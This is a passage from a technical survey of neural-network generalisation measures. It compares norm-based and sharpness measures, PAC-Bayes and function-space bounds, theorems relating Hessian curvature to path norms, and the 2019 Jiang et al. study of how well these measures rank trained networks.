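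The experiments covered three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, two optimisers and two stopping rules. Each of the 28 combinations of learning rate, optimiser and stopping rule had eight random seeds. The table converts the median score over the six architecture-dataset pairs into the typical factor by which a measure differed.

| Measure | Typical factor |
|---|---|
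| Number of weights | 1.00 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, noise scaled to the weights | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 1.23 |
| Sharpness (1/σ), noise scaled to the weights | 1.27 |
| Sharpness (1/σ), equal noise on every weight | 1.52 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, equal noise on every weight | 1.68 |
| Parameter norm | 2.45 |
| Path norm divided by the margin | 2.57 |
| Path norm | 2.92 |
| Product of spectral norms | 3 × 10²⁸ |

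The table only partly supports the general claim that measures computed from trained weights are fragile. Norms varied much more than sharpness, and scaling the noise to the weights made sharpness vary even less. This test gives fairly good support for measuring perturbations relative to weight size.

Stability alone does not make a good measure, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge. The number of weights is the same for every network in a group, so it scores perfectly on stability but cannot predict any difference between the networks. The PAC-Bayes measure with scaled noise may be stable for a similar reason, since its penalty can depend mainly on the number of weights.

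The score also depends on a measure's mathematical form. Replacing the product of spectral norms with its 50th root does not change how networks rank, but it lowers the score for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 53.8 to about 1.1. A high score therefore does not show that a measure ranks networks badly, whereas rank correlation does test how well it ranks them.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes. Test error fell with more data, but norm-based bounds, including that of Bartlett and colleagues, increased. These bounds divide by √n, where n is the number of training examples, but the weights moved further from their initial values as the training set grew, and the norms rose faster than √n. Nagarajan and Kolter stopped each run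 once the network had fitted nearly all its examples with a fixed margin, so changes in the margin do not explain the result.

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a limit on uniform convergence, the method behind these bounds. A uniform bound limits the difference between training and test error for every function in a class at once. The smallest class that can be used contains only the functions that training produces, but they constructed cases in which even the bound for that class fails to explain generalisation.

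A simplified version of their linear example has 1,000 training examples with labels y of +1 or −1. Each input x consists of one informative number, y/√1000, and ten million random noise values whose squares add up to about 2. Training produces the weights y₁x₁ + … + y₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀. On a new input, the informative number contributes y to the score. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the noise contributes only about 0.02 in either direction and the classifier is almost always right.

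On a training input, the example's own noise adds another 2y, for a total score of about 3y. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the new training set is exactly as likely to occur as the original, but the classifier's score on each of its examples is about y − 2y = −y, so it gets them all wrong. A uniform bound must also hold for this classifier on the reversed set, where training error is 1 and test error is close to 0. The bound must then be close to 1, even though the classifier generalises almost perfectly.

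This argument applies to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far training error can exceed test error. Zhang notes that Negrea and colleagues found a way around it in 2019, by applying uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained network and separately bounding the difference in performance between the two. In the example, the substitute could keep the informative weight and set all the noise weights to zero.

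Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic generalization measures are nowhere to be found*, studied bounds that depend only on the training set and the learned function, such as margin bounds. They proved that in the overparameterised setting, no such bound can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

Suppose a coin toss determines the correct label of each of a huge number of possible inputs, and the training set reveals a few of these labels. One learning algorithm fits the training set and assigns the remaining labels by tossing its own coin, so its error is about ½. Another has all the correct labels built in, so its error is zero. Both produce a random-looking function that fits the training set, and nothing in the function or the training set indicates which algorithm produced it. A bound computed from only the function and the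 training set must therefore be wrong by at least ¼ on average for one of the two algorithms.

This argument does not apply to bounds that also depend on the learning algorithm, but Gastpar and colleagues showed that such bounds involve a trade-off between how well the algorithm learns and how tight the bound can be. Their result rules out a universally tight bound, but a measure might still work for networks trained by gradient descent on natural images.

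A bound's tightness is also a poor guide to whether it explains generalisation. Zhang and Louis examined PAC-Bayes bounds computed after compressing a network and rounding its weights. The compressed network's training error was large and made up much of the bound, although the original network could fit the training data almost perfectly. The complexity term, the divergence from the prior, stayed almost constant as the training set grew. They conclude that such a bound may reflect how well the network was compressed more than why the original network generalises.

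### A bound over functions

Zhang and Louis favour a function-space bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed earlier. It uses the marginal likelihood P rather than trained weights. P is the probability that an architecture with randomly chosen weights labels all n training examples correctly. A high P means that the architecture favours functions that fit the data even before training.

The link to test error takes only a few steps. A function with an error rate of at least ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Averaged over training sets, the random functions that have such an error rate and still fit the data therefore have a total probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. By Markov's inequality, this total exceeds (1 − ε)ⁿ/q with probability at most q. If one now draws a random function from those that fit the data, the chance that its error is at least ε is at most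 (1 − ε)ⁿ/(qP). Setting this chance to q as well gives

−ln(1 − ε) = (ln(1/P) + 2 ln(1/q)) / n

The full bound replaces n with n − 1 and adds ln n to the numerator, because the chosen ε depends on the training set through P.

For 10,000 examples with random labels from two classes, P is 2^(−10,000) on average. This gives an error bound of about 0.50, which matches the true error of guessing. For a fully connected network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, Zhang and Louis report a bound of 0.142, which corresponds to a P of roughly e^(−1500). The test error was about 0.03, so the bound is loose but informative.

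These probabilities are too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting how many fit the data, so Zhang and Louis approximate the network by one with infinitely wide layers. With random weights, its outputs follow a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs for any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. One can then approximate the probability of the correct labels from the covariances between outputs.

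The bound ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly and roughly matched how quickly test error fell with more data. It also rose steadily with label noise. For ResNet-50 on MNIST, it rose from 0.101 with the original pixels to 0.504 with shuffled pixels. These results are for two-class versions of the datasets, so they are not exactly comparable with measures computed on the original ten-class tasks.

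The bound is stable under changes in training because its calculation doesn't involve training. In the ResNet-50 experiment on the original digits, test error ranged from 0.014 to 0.025 depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule, but the bound was 0.101 for every network. It can therefore help to compare datasets or architectures, but it can't rank networks that share both. It also doesn't account for feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal features to the data during training, because the Gaussian process approximation leaves this out.

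### Objections and replies

One of three objections that Zhang and Louis discuss to their position is that a good measure should be sensitive to the optimiser, because different optimisers can lead to functions that generalise differently. They agree that a measure should respond when the learned function changes in a way that matters, but they criticise measures that change greatly while test error and predictions stay essentially the same.

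The experiments support this complaint to different degrees. The equivalent learning-rate schedules keep the function the same, so any change in a measure must come from the weights. The comparisons between SGD and Adam match only the approximate test error. Two networks with 10% error can misclassify different images, and a measure may legitimately give different values for different functions. But a measure meant to predict test error should not differ by a factor of a million between networks with similar test error.

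Another objection is that researchers have already corrected the worst problems, for example by scaling sharpness to the weights, using the whole distribution of margins, or measuring the distance from the initial weights. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested normalised measures of these kinds and still found reversals. Their reply is convincing for the distance from the initial weights, which had a higher instability score than the path norm, but less so for scaled sharpness, which was among the steadier measures. Their score tables also omit Kwon et al.'s adaptive sharpness and Petzka et al.'s relative flatness. Zhang and Louis recommend developing measures that are invariant to rescaling, so they do not reject every measure computed from trained weights.

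The remaining objection is that the Gaussian process only approximates real networks, which have finite width, often train on augmented data, and can outperform their infinitely wide counterparts. The bound also applies to a random function that fits the data, whereas users deploy one particular trained network. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and describe the bound as a tool for calibration. They propose repeating the audit where the approximation is poor. If the bound no longer tracked test error there but a rescaling-invariant measure of the trained weights still did, they would count that as evidence for the measure.

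## When a norm and sharpness are the same quantity

In the two-weight network, the Hessian trace and the squared parameter norm both equal a² + b². When the two quantities are equal, one can compute sharpness from the weights without perturbing them, and either measure can replace the other. Theorems establish a close match for some simple networks, but they depend on conditions that most practical networks violate.

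### Linear models and 36 small networks

The match already fails in a model with a single layer of weights. Let the output be w · x and the loss half the mean squared error. The Hessian is then

H = average over examples of xxᵀ

which does not contain w. All linear models trained on the same data therefore have the same sharpness, although their norms and test errors can differ.

In a linear model, the norm equals the rate at which the output changes with the input, because the gradient of w · x with respect to x is w, whose length is ‖w‖. Sa-Couto, Ramos and Wichert call this rate "output sharpness" in *The Smooth Output Assumption* (2022). The name is misleading because this function-space measure involves changing the input, not the weights.

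The test used MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with 1,000 for training and the other 59,000 for testing. Among 57 linear models with random features, the weight norm had a correlation of 0.965 with squared test error but no clear relationship with test accuracy. The correlation with squared error is not surprising. Each model was the solution nearest to a random starting point, so a large norm could come from random weights that the training data did not constrain.

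Sa-Couto and colleagues then trained 36 networks with tanh units, one to six hidden layers and about 1,000 to 14,000 weights. The correlation with test accuracy was −0.390 for the average weight norm and −0.901 for output sharpness. With ReLU units, the correlation for output sharpness was −0.756. The norm and the sensitivity to inputs are therefore no longer interchangeable once a network has hidden layers. Some of the advantage of output sharpness may come from depth, since deeper networks had lower output sharpness. They did not measure how the loss responds to perturbed weights, so the study does not compare norms with sharpness in the usual sense.

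### From the learning rate to the generalisation gap

In a two-layer network, the slope of the output with respect to a weight in one layer contains weights from the other, so curvature depends on weight size. Wu and Su (2023) use this in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* to connect the learning rate to the generalisation gap in four steps.

First, the learning rate η limits curvature. Near a minimum, gradient descent multiplies a small deviation along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh at each step. The deviation grows if h is greater than 2/η, so gradient descent can only settle where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η.

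SGD with one example per step has to meet a stricter condition. Suppose the network fits every training example exactly, and let g be the slope of its output on one example with respect to the weights. With squared loss, the trace of H is the average of ‖g‖². A step on one example turns a small deviation δ into δ − ηg(g · δ). If δ is random with variance 1 in every direction, its squared length changes on average by −2η‖g‖² + η²‖g‖⁴. For deviations not to grow on average over the examples, we need

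average of ‖g‖⁴ ≤ (2/η) × average of ‖g‖²

The left side is at least the square of the average of ‖g‖², so

trace(H) ≤ 2/η

The second step turns curvature into a norm. Consider a two-layer ReLU network without biases,

f(x) = the sum over hidden units j of aⱼ × ReLU(wⱼ · x)

with d input values, and let the inputs be uniform on a sphere of radius √d. The slope with respect to aⱼ is ReLU(wⱼ · x). The slope with respect to wⱼ is aⱼx if the unit is active and zero otherwise. By symmetry, every unit is active on half of the sphere. Averaging over the sphere gives

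trace(H) = ½ × the sum over units of (‖wⱼ‖² + d × aⱼ²)

This is a squared parameter norm that counts each output weight d times. Wu and Su prove that the relationship holds up to a constant factor on a finite training set once the number of examples n exceeds roughly d log d. With about d² log d examples, the largest eigenvalue is within a constant factor of the ordinary squared parameter norm.

The third step goes from this sum to a path norm, P, which adds up |aⱼ| × ‖wⱼ‖ over the hidden units. Since p² + q² is never less than 2pq, each term ‖wⱼ‖² + d × aⱼ² is at least 2√d × |aⱼ| × ‖wⱼ‖, and therefore

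trace(H) ≥ √d × P

The last step is a capacity bound, in which the gap is at most of order dP²/n. Putting the steps together gives

gap ≲ dP²/n ≤ trace(H)²/n ≤ 4/(η²n)

up to constants and logarithms. Doubling the learning rate divides the bound by four. Ordinary gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue, so at the same learning rate its bound is d times higher. It can also use a learning rate about √d times larger, and the two bounds are then equal.

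In this setting, the third step guarantees a small gap when sharpness is low. The gap can also be small when sharpness is high, because rescaling a unit can raise the trace without changing P.

The theorem assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, labels that are a bounded, noiseless function of the input, squared loss, zero training loss and a network without bias terms. Its bound is also loose, because it includes a factor of (ln n)³, which is about 780 for 10,000 examples.

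The experiments followed the predicted trends under less favourable conditions than the theorem assumes. Wu and Su trained networks with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10,100 weights on 300 examples, starting from large random weights. As they raised the learning rate of SGD, the trace stayed close to 2/η, and the path norm and test error both fell. At matched learning rates, SGD still generalised better than gradient descent, even at very high rates where SGD had the larger path norm. The path norm therefore does not fully explain the difference between the two methods.

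### Why the choice of curvature measure matters

In a diagonal linear network, the trace and the largest eigenvalue correspond to different norms. The output of this network is the sum of aⱼbⱼxⱼ, so it is a linear model with coefficients aⱼbⱼ. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1 and enough data, Wu and Su show that

trace(H) ≈ the sum over j of (aⱼ² + bⱼ²)

largest eigenvalue ≈ the largest value of aⱼ² + bⱼ²

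The trace is the squared parameter norm, and it is at least twice the sum of the absolute coefficients, so limiting the trace limits that sum and therefore capacity. Limiting the largest eigenvalue limits only the size of the largest coefficient. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs and every aⱼ and bⱼ equal to 1 has a trace of 2,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 2. If all but three of the coefficients are zero, the trace can fall to 6 while the largest eigenvalue is still 2.

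SGD limits the trace, while gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue. In an experiment with 300 training examples and 1,000 inputs, three of which mattered, raising the learning rate greatly reduced test error for SGD but hardly changed it for gradient descent.

### Hidden units with biases

Adding biases to the hidden units can break the link between sharpness and the path norm. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies inputs of d values, each 1 or −1, labelled with the product of the first two. It measures sharpness by the Hessian trace and compares networks that fit the training set exactly.

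If the networks have no biases, all the flattest ones generalise. Wen and colleagues prove that the path norms of these networks stay below a constant that does not depend on d, so the expected squared error is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. This agrees with Wu and Su's theorem, which Wen and colleagues did not know about when they first published their result.

With biases in the first layer, a network can memorise each training example with a separate hidden unit. The unit's weight vector points towards the training input, and its threshold is just below the value that this input produces, so the unit is active only on that input. Its output weight supplies the right label. On every unseen input, all the hidden units are inactive and the network outputs zero.

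This network is as flat as any that fits the data. To see why, append a 1 to each input for the bias and call the result x′. If a is the list of output weights of the units active on x, and h the list of their values, the squared slope of the output with respect to the weights is

‖a‖² × ‖x′‖² + ‖h‖² ≥ 2‖x′‖ × |a · h| = 2‖x′‖ × |y|

because a · h has to equal the label y. The memorising network reaches this lower limit on every training example. So does a network with four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, which gives the right answer on all inputs. For 30 inputs and 100 training examples, the two networks compare as follows, with biases left out of the path norm.

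| | Memorising network | Four-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Path norm | at least 274 | 5.7 |
| Error rate on new inputs | almost 100% | 0% |

Wu and Su's argument fails at its second step, from curvature to the sum of squared weights. That step relied on every unit being active on half of the inputs. A unit that is active on a single example affects the curvature only through its value on that example. If its threshold is a distance ε below the example, its incoming weights must be proportional to 1/ε to produce the required value. As ε shrinks, the weights and the path norm grow without limit, but the trace does not change. The capacity bound based on the path norm still holds, and here the path norm, unlike sharpness, distinguishes the two networks.

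Wen and colleagues also used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to test whether training reaches the solutions that generalise. SAM computes each step from the gradient at slightly perturbed weights, so it favours flat minima.

| Two-layer architecture | All of the flattest solutions generalise | SAM's solution generalised |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the first layer | No | No |
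| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In networks with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but its solution generalised much worse. SAM's test performance declined after 4,000 epochs.

The two kinds of normalisation differ in whether they penalise units that are rarely active. Batch normalisation divides a unit's value by its typical size over the whole training set, so a unit active on one example in 100 has a normalised value of 10 on that example, compared with 2 for a unit active on a quarter of the examples. The larger value makes the output more sensitive to the later weights, so memorising raises the curvature. The proof for this architecture requires a training set in which all four combinations of the first two inputs appear with each setting of the other inputs, but SAM generalised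 without this condition.

Layer normalisation divides by the norm of the vector of hidden values on a single example, which doesn't depend on how often a unit is active. Memorising networks are therefore still among the flattest, so low sharpness alone cannot explain why SAM reached nearly perfect test accuracy. Wen and colleagues do not identify what else guides the training.

### Matrix factorisation and deep linear networks

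In linear networks with several layers, the flattest solutions often have a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Penalising the nuclear norm is a standard way to find a matrix of low rank. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, study a two-layer version, in which the product of two matrices A and B has to reproduce a target matrix M. If training uses every entry of M and the loss is the sum of squared errors, then at any exact solution

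scaled trace(H) = 2(‖A‖_F² + ‖B‖_F²)

For a square matrix, the scaled trace is the ordinary trace divided by the number of rows. The flattest solutions are therefore exactly those with the smallest parameter norm, and the square of that norm is twice the nuclear norm of M. The two-weight network is the case where M is the number 1.

The equality fails when training uses only some linear measurements of M. The flattest solutions then minimise the nuclear norm of a rescaled matrix, and the rescaling depends on the measurements. These solutions still recover M exactly from enough random measurements. The number required is proportional to the rank of M times its larger dimension, which is the same order as for direct minimisation of the nuclear norm. When the measurements are individual entries of M, Ding and colleagues prove only approximate recovery.

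Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extend the result to L layers. Let M now be the product of all the weight matrices, with d₀ inputs and d_L outputs. If the measurements preserve the lengths of rank-one matrices to within a fraction δ, the lowest Hessian trace that can produce M is within a factor of 1 ± δ of

L × (d₀d_L)^(1/L) × (nuclear norm of M)^(2 − 2/L)

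The nuclear norm of the flattest solution is therefore at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the smallest possible, or 1.22 times if δ is 0.1.

The norm that the flattest solutions minimise affects how many measurements they need to recover the true matrix. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank one, the flattest solution needs on the order of 200 random measurements, up to logarithmic factors. The exact solution with the smallest Frobenius norm needs on the order of 10,000. After 2,000 measurements, its expected squared error is still 80% of the true matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

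The norm also depends on how the network represents the function. In a diagonal network, where each layer only rescales each input separately, greater depth weakens the preference for solutions with few nonzero coefficients, which disappears in the limit of infinite depth. In a network with full weight matrices, the preference for a small nuclear norm remains at every depth. Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the difference to the off-diagonal weights, which contribute to the Hessian trace even when they are zero.

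Measuring sharpness by the largest Hessian eigenvalue leads to another norm, the spectral norm. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) proves that a two-layer factorisation is flattest exactly when each factor's spectral norm is the square root of the target's largest singular value. For training with a norm penalty, *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) gives a lower bound on the Hessian trace at every minimum, but leaves open whether any minimum reaches it.

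Even in linear networks, a difference in sharpness may have nothing to do with generalisation. In *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, Marion and Chizat (2024) study networks with a single output and show that the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the flattest minimum grows in proportion to depth. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the best linear predictor has length 1, their upper and lower bounds on this eigenvalue coincide at 2L for a network with L layers. The flattest 20-layer network then has a largest eigenvalue of 40, compared with 4 for the flattest two-layer network, although both compute the same function. When there are more examples than input dimensions and the inputs vary in every direction, all minima compute that function, so differences in sharpness between them do not affect test error.

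### A path norm weighted by the data

For two-layer ReLU networks with biases, curvature still limits a path norm, but one that gives little weight to units that are rarely active. Dan Qiao and colleagues used this idea in 2024 for networks with a single input and noisy labels. They proved that the gap of any stable solution, one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η, vanishes as the training set grows. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended the analysis to many inputs. Their weighted path norm is

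the sum over units of |aⱼ| × ‖wⱼ‖ × g(unit j)

The weight g is roughly the square of the share of training examples that activate the unit, times the average distance by which these examples lie beyond its threshold. One calculates the same quantity for the examples on the other side of the threshold and uses the smaller of the two. If all the inputs have length at most R, then

weighted path norm ≤ ½ × largest eigenvalue − ½ + (R + 1) × √(2 × training loss)

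The inequality holds even if the network has not fitted the training set. It also explains why memorising units can be flat. Such a unit has a path norm proportional to 1/ε, but the example that activates it lies only ε beyond the threshold, so the two factors cancel. Squaring the unit's activation share contributes a further factor of 1/n².

The weighting restricts large weights less as the input dimension d grows. For inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the weighting on a unit whose threshold is a distance t from the centre behaves like (1 − t)^(d + 2). At t = 0.5, this is 1/8 when d = 1 and 1/4,096 when d = 10. A network with high-dimensional inputs can therefore use large weights near the edge of the ball with little effect on its curvature.

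As a result, the guarantee from flatness weakens as the input dimension grows, an example of the curse of dimensionality. Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove that, with n training examples and d input dimensions, the worst generalisation gap among stable solutions shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), while a bound for networks with small norms shrinks as n^(−1/4) in any dimension. Halving the norm-based bound takes 16 times as many examples, while halving the lower limit for stable solutions takes about 45 times as many with ten input dimensions and about 1.6 quadrillion times as many with 100.

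These rates describe the worst stable solution, which training might never find, but in the experiments it did find solutions of this kind. Liang, Qiao and colleagues trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples but kept large weights. The network fitted the noise, and its mean squared error was 1.105. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. Both settings changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

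The outcome also depends on the shape of the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, show that when the inputs lie on a sphere, a network with biases and at most n hidden units can fit any labels with a largest eigenvalue of at most

1 + (D² + 2)/n

where D is the largest absolute label. With 1,000 examples and labels of 1 and −1, this is 1.003, so the solution is stable at any learning rate up to about 1.99. Wu and Su's positive result also concerns inputs on a sphere. Removing the biases of the hidden units restores a guarantee there, with a gap of order n^(−1/4).

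Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than they have input values, which makes it harder for a unit to isolate one example. For data spread over several balls of dimension m within a larger space, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues prove that the gap of a stable solution is at most of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), however many input values each example has. They also trained networks on two distributions with 50 input values per example and label noise of variance 1. On a sphere, the network's squared error relative to the noiseless labels was 1.02, so it had memorised the noise. On a union of 20 lines, the error was 0.07. With noisy labels on 30,000 examples, networks fitted the noise quickly on random Gaussian inputs but did not fit it for tens of thousands of steps on MNIST images.

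### Logistic loss

All of these theorems use squared loss, but most classifiers train with logistic or cross-entropy loss, under which curvature can fall as the weights grow. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, construct networks with one input that fit any set of n labels with a margin of γ on every example. The largest eigenvalue is at most of order

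(n²γ + 1) × e^(−γ)

With 100 examples, this expression is about 4.5 at a margin of 10 and 0.0004 at a margin of 20. With squared loss and a single input, every network that fits noisy labels exactly is sharp, so the 2024 guarantee does not apply there.

Qiao and Wang recover a guarantee by also limiting the parameter norm. Without this limit, they obtain near-optimal error rates only where the correct probabilities are not close to 0 or 1, and only by assuming that the network already generalises to some extent. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches the solutions they describe.

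### Deep ReLU networks

No comparable theorem shows that sharpness is equivalent to a norm in deep ReLU networks, but some of the negative results extend to them. Wen and colleagues' memorising construction works at any depth if the first layer has biases and each training input is a corner of the smallest convex region containing them all.

A weaker relationship, in which a weight norm multiplies sharpness, holds much more widely. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, build on earlier work by Ma and Ying. The first layer multiplies the input x by its weight matrix W₁, so changing x has a similar effect to changing W₁. For a network of any depth that fits the training set exactly under squared loss,

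average squared sensitivity to inputs ≤ (‖W₁‖₂² / smallest squared input length) × trace(H)

The sensitivity on the left is the largest rate at which the output can change with the input, so it is closely related to Sa-Couto and colleagues' output sharpness. The sensitivity depends only on the function, but rescaling the weights changes the right side. In the two-weight network, the sensitivity is 1 in both settings, while the right side is 2 at (1, 1) and 10,001 at (10, 0.1). Two deep networks can therefore have the same sharpness and very different limits on their sensitivity.

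Chen and colleagues point out that, because of the norm factor, sharpness can correlate positively with the bound in one experiment and negatively in another. They derive tighter versions that include the sensitivity at every layer or use rescaling-invariant sharpness. Across 181 pretrained image transformers, sharpness correlated positively with their measures of sensitivity, although they had to compute sharpness with squared loss and the networks had been trained with cross-entropy. They conclude that sharpness measures how strongly a network compresses small differences between inputs, which need not determine how well the network generalises.

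These results do not justify substituting a norm for sharpness, or sharpness for a norm, in a deep classifier with biases and cross-entropy loss. The two may still be correlated across networks produced by ordinary training, but only experiments can establish whether they are.

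## Do the correlations survive changing one training setting at a time?

Norms and sharpness might both track the generalisation gap in ordinary training, even where no theorem connects them. One can test this by training many networks and comparing their ranking by each measure with their ranking by generalisation gap, but the result depends on how the networks differ from one another. Jiang and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind in 2019. Later researchers adopted its methods and revised several of its conclusions.

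### 2,187 networks from seven settings

Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied seven settings: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Each setting had three values, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The batch sizes were 32, 64 and 128, and the optimisers were SGD with momentum, Adam and RMSProp, the last two of which both adapt the step size for each weight. Five repeats and a further set of networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, brought the total above 10,000.

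Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. If it had stopped after a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted which ones generalised better. The stopping rule did not remove this effect completely, because Jiang and colleagues estimated the loss from 100 random batches, so the final values varied slightly around 0.01. These small differences had a rank correlation of 0.149 with the generalisation gap.

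Jiang and colleagues left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Networks trained with it often cannot reach a loss of 0.01, but they generalise better. A measure that only reflected the training loss would pick out these networks and appear to predict generalisation. All the networks used batch normalisation, which Jiang and colleagues merged into the preceding layers before computing any measure. Merging removes the arbitrary scale of the weights that may have distorted Zhang and Louis's path norms.

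### A score for one setting at a time

Plain rank correlation counts every pair of networks, including pairs that differ in all seven settings, so one influential setting can dominate the result. Suppose four networks have these values:

| Network | Depth | Dropout rate | Generalisation gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 blocks | 0 | 20% | 5 |
| B | 2 blocks | 0.5 | 16% | 6 |
| C | 8 blocks | 0 | 12% | 1 |
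| D | 8 blocks | 0.5 | 8% | 2 |

The measure orders four of the six pairs correctly, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. It correctly orders both pairs that differ only in depth (A with C and B with D), so tau for depth is 1. It misorders both pairs that differ only in dropout (A with B and C with D), so tau for dropout is −1. The average of the two is 0. The plain correlation was positive only because the measure also orders the remaining pairs correctly. Those pairs, A with D and B with C, differ in both settings, and depth has the larger effect.

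Jiang and colleagues call this average the granulated Kendall's coefficient. For setting i, they fix the other six settings, compute tau for the three networks that remain, and average the result over all 3⁶ = 729 combinations of the other settings. This gives ψᵢ, and the controlled score is

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" computes a controlled score by changing one training setting at a time and averaging the resulting correlations over seven settings. A measure that responds to only one setting therefore cannot be expected to score more than 1/7, or about 0.14. For example, a measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth would score only 0.11 in the paper's experiment, although its plain correlation with generalisation would be 0.362.

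### Plain and controlled scores

Jiang and colleagues measured sharpness by searching for the largest perturbation that kept the training error at or below 10%, rather than fixing the perturbation's size and recording the rise in loss. Their worst-case sharpness bound depends mainly on ‖w‖²/α², where α is the largest change they could allow in every weight. The magnitude-aware version, a form of adaptive sharpness, allows each weight w to change by up to α′|w| plus a small constant, and the measure is 1/α′². The PAC-Bayes versions use random noise instead of the worst perturbation.

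The gap here is test error minus training error.

| Measure | Plain correlation | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes sharpness | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 |
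| True gap with added noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The last row shows a baseline that ranks the networks by their true gaps after adding random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness does slightly better than this baseline on the controlled score but much worse on plain correlation. Noise changes the order of networks more easily when they differ in only one setting, because their gaps are often similar.

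A controlled score of 0.516 means that the measure ordered about 76% of the pairs correctly. The path norm ordered about 66% correctly, and the parameter norm 53%, which is hardly better than guessing. The spectral bound, a version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound for convolutional networks, ordered only 28% correctly, and its correlation was negative for all seven settings. Bartlett and colleagues had found that spectral complexity separated true from random labels, but it did not correctly rank networks trained on the same labels with different settings.

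The path norm did about as well as magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes sharpness, although these scores are often taken to show that sharpness measures predict generalisation better than norms. The two sharpness measures that scale perturbations to the weights differ by 0.2, far more than the weaker one differs from the path norm. Random variation between training runs cannot explain a difference of 0.2, because the standard deviation of the controlled score over the five repeats was below 0.007 for every norm and sharpness measure.

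### Where the measures succeed and fail

The controlled score averages seven scores, one for each setting, and these differ widely. The table below compares three measures with a rule of thumb for each setting, which predicts the generalisation gap from that setting alone. The rules predict a smaller gap for smaller batches, more dropout, higher learning rates, more weight decay, and deeper or wider networks. For optimisers, the rule predicts the smallest gap for SGD with momentum, then Adam, then RMSProp.

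| Setting that varies | Rule of thumb | Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness | Path norm | Parameter norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.652 | 0.570 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| Dropout rate | 0.969 | 0.148 | 0.270 | −0.516 |
| Learning rate | 0.733 | 0.762 | 0.049 | 0.174 |
| Depth | 0.909 | 0.824 | 0.934 | 0.330 |
| Optimiser | −0.055 | 0.297 | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Weight decay | 0.735 | 0.741 | 0.338 | 0.124 |
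| Width | 0.171 | 0.269 | 0.178 | −0.170 |

When only the learning rate or only the weight decay changes, sharpness ranks the networks by generalisation about as well as the setting itself does. This is a good result because the same measure works in both cases without any information about either setting.

The measures fail most clearly when dropout is varied. More dropout reduced the generalisation gap in about 98% of pairs, but it usually increased the parameter norm and the spectral bound, contrary to the capacity argument. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the randomness dropout adds to training may be part of the reason the norms grow. Sharpness did not do much better. The magnitude-aware version ordered 57% of the pairs correctly, and the worst-case bound had a score of −0.359. This is consistent with a later experiment by Kwon and colleagues, in which neither ordinary nor adaptive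 sharpness predicted the effect of dropout.

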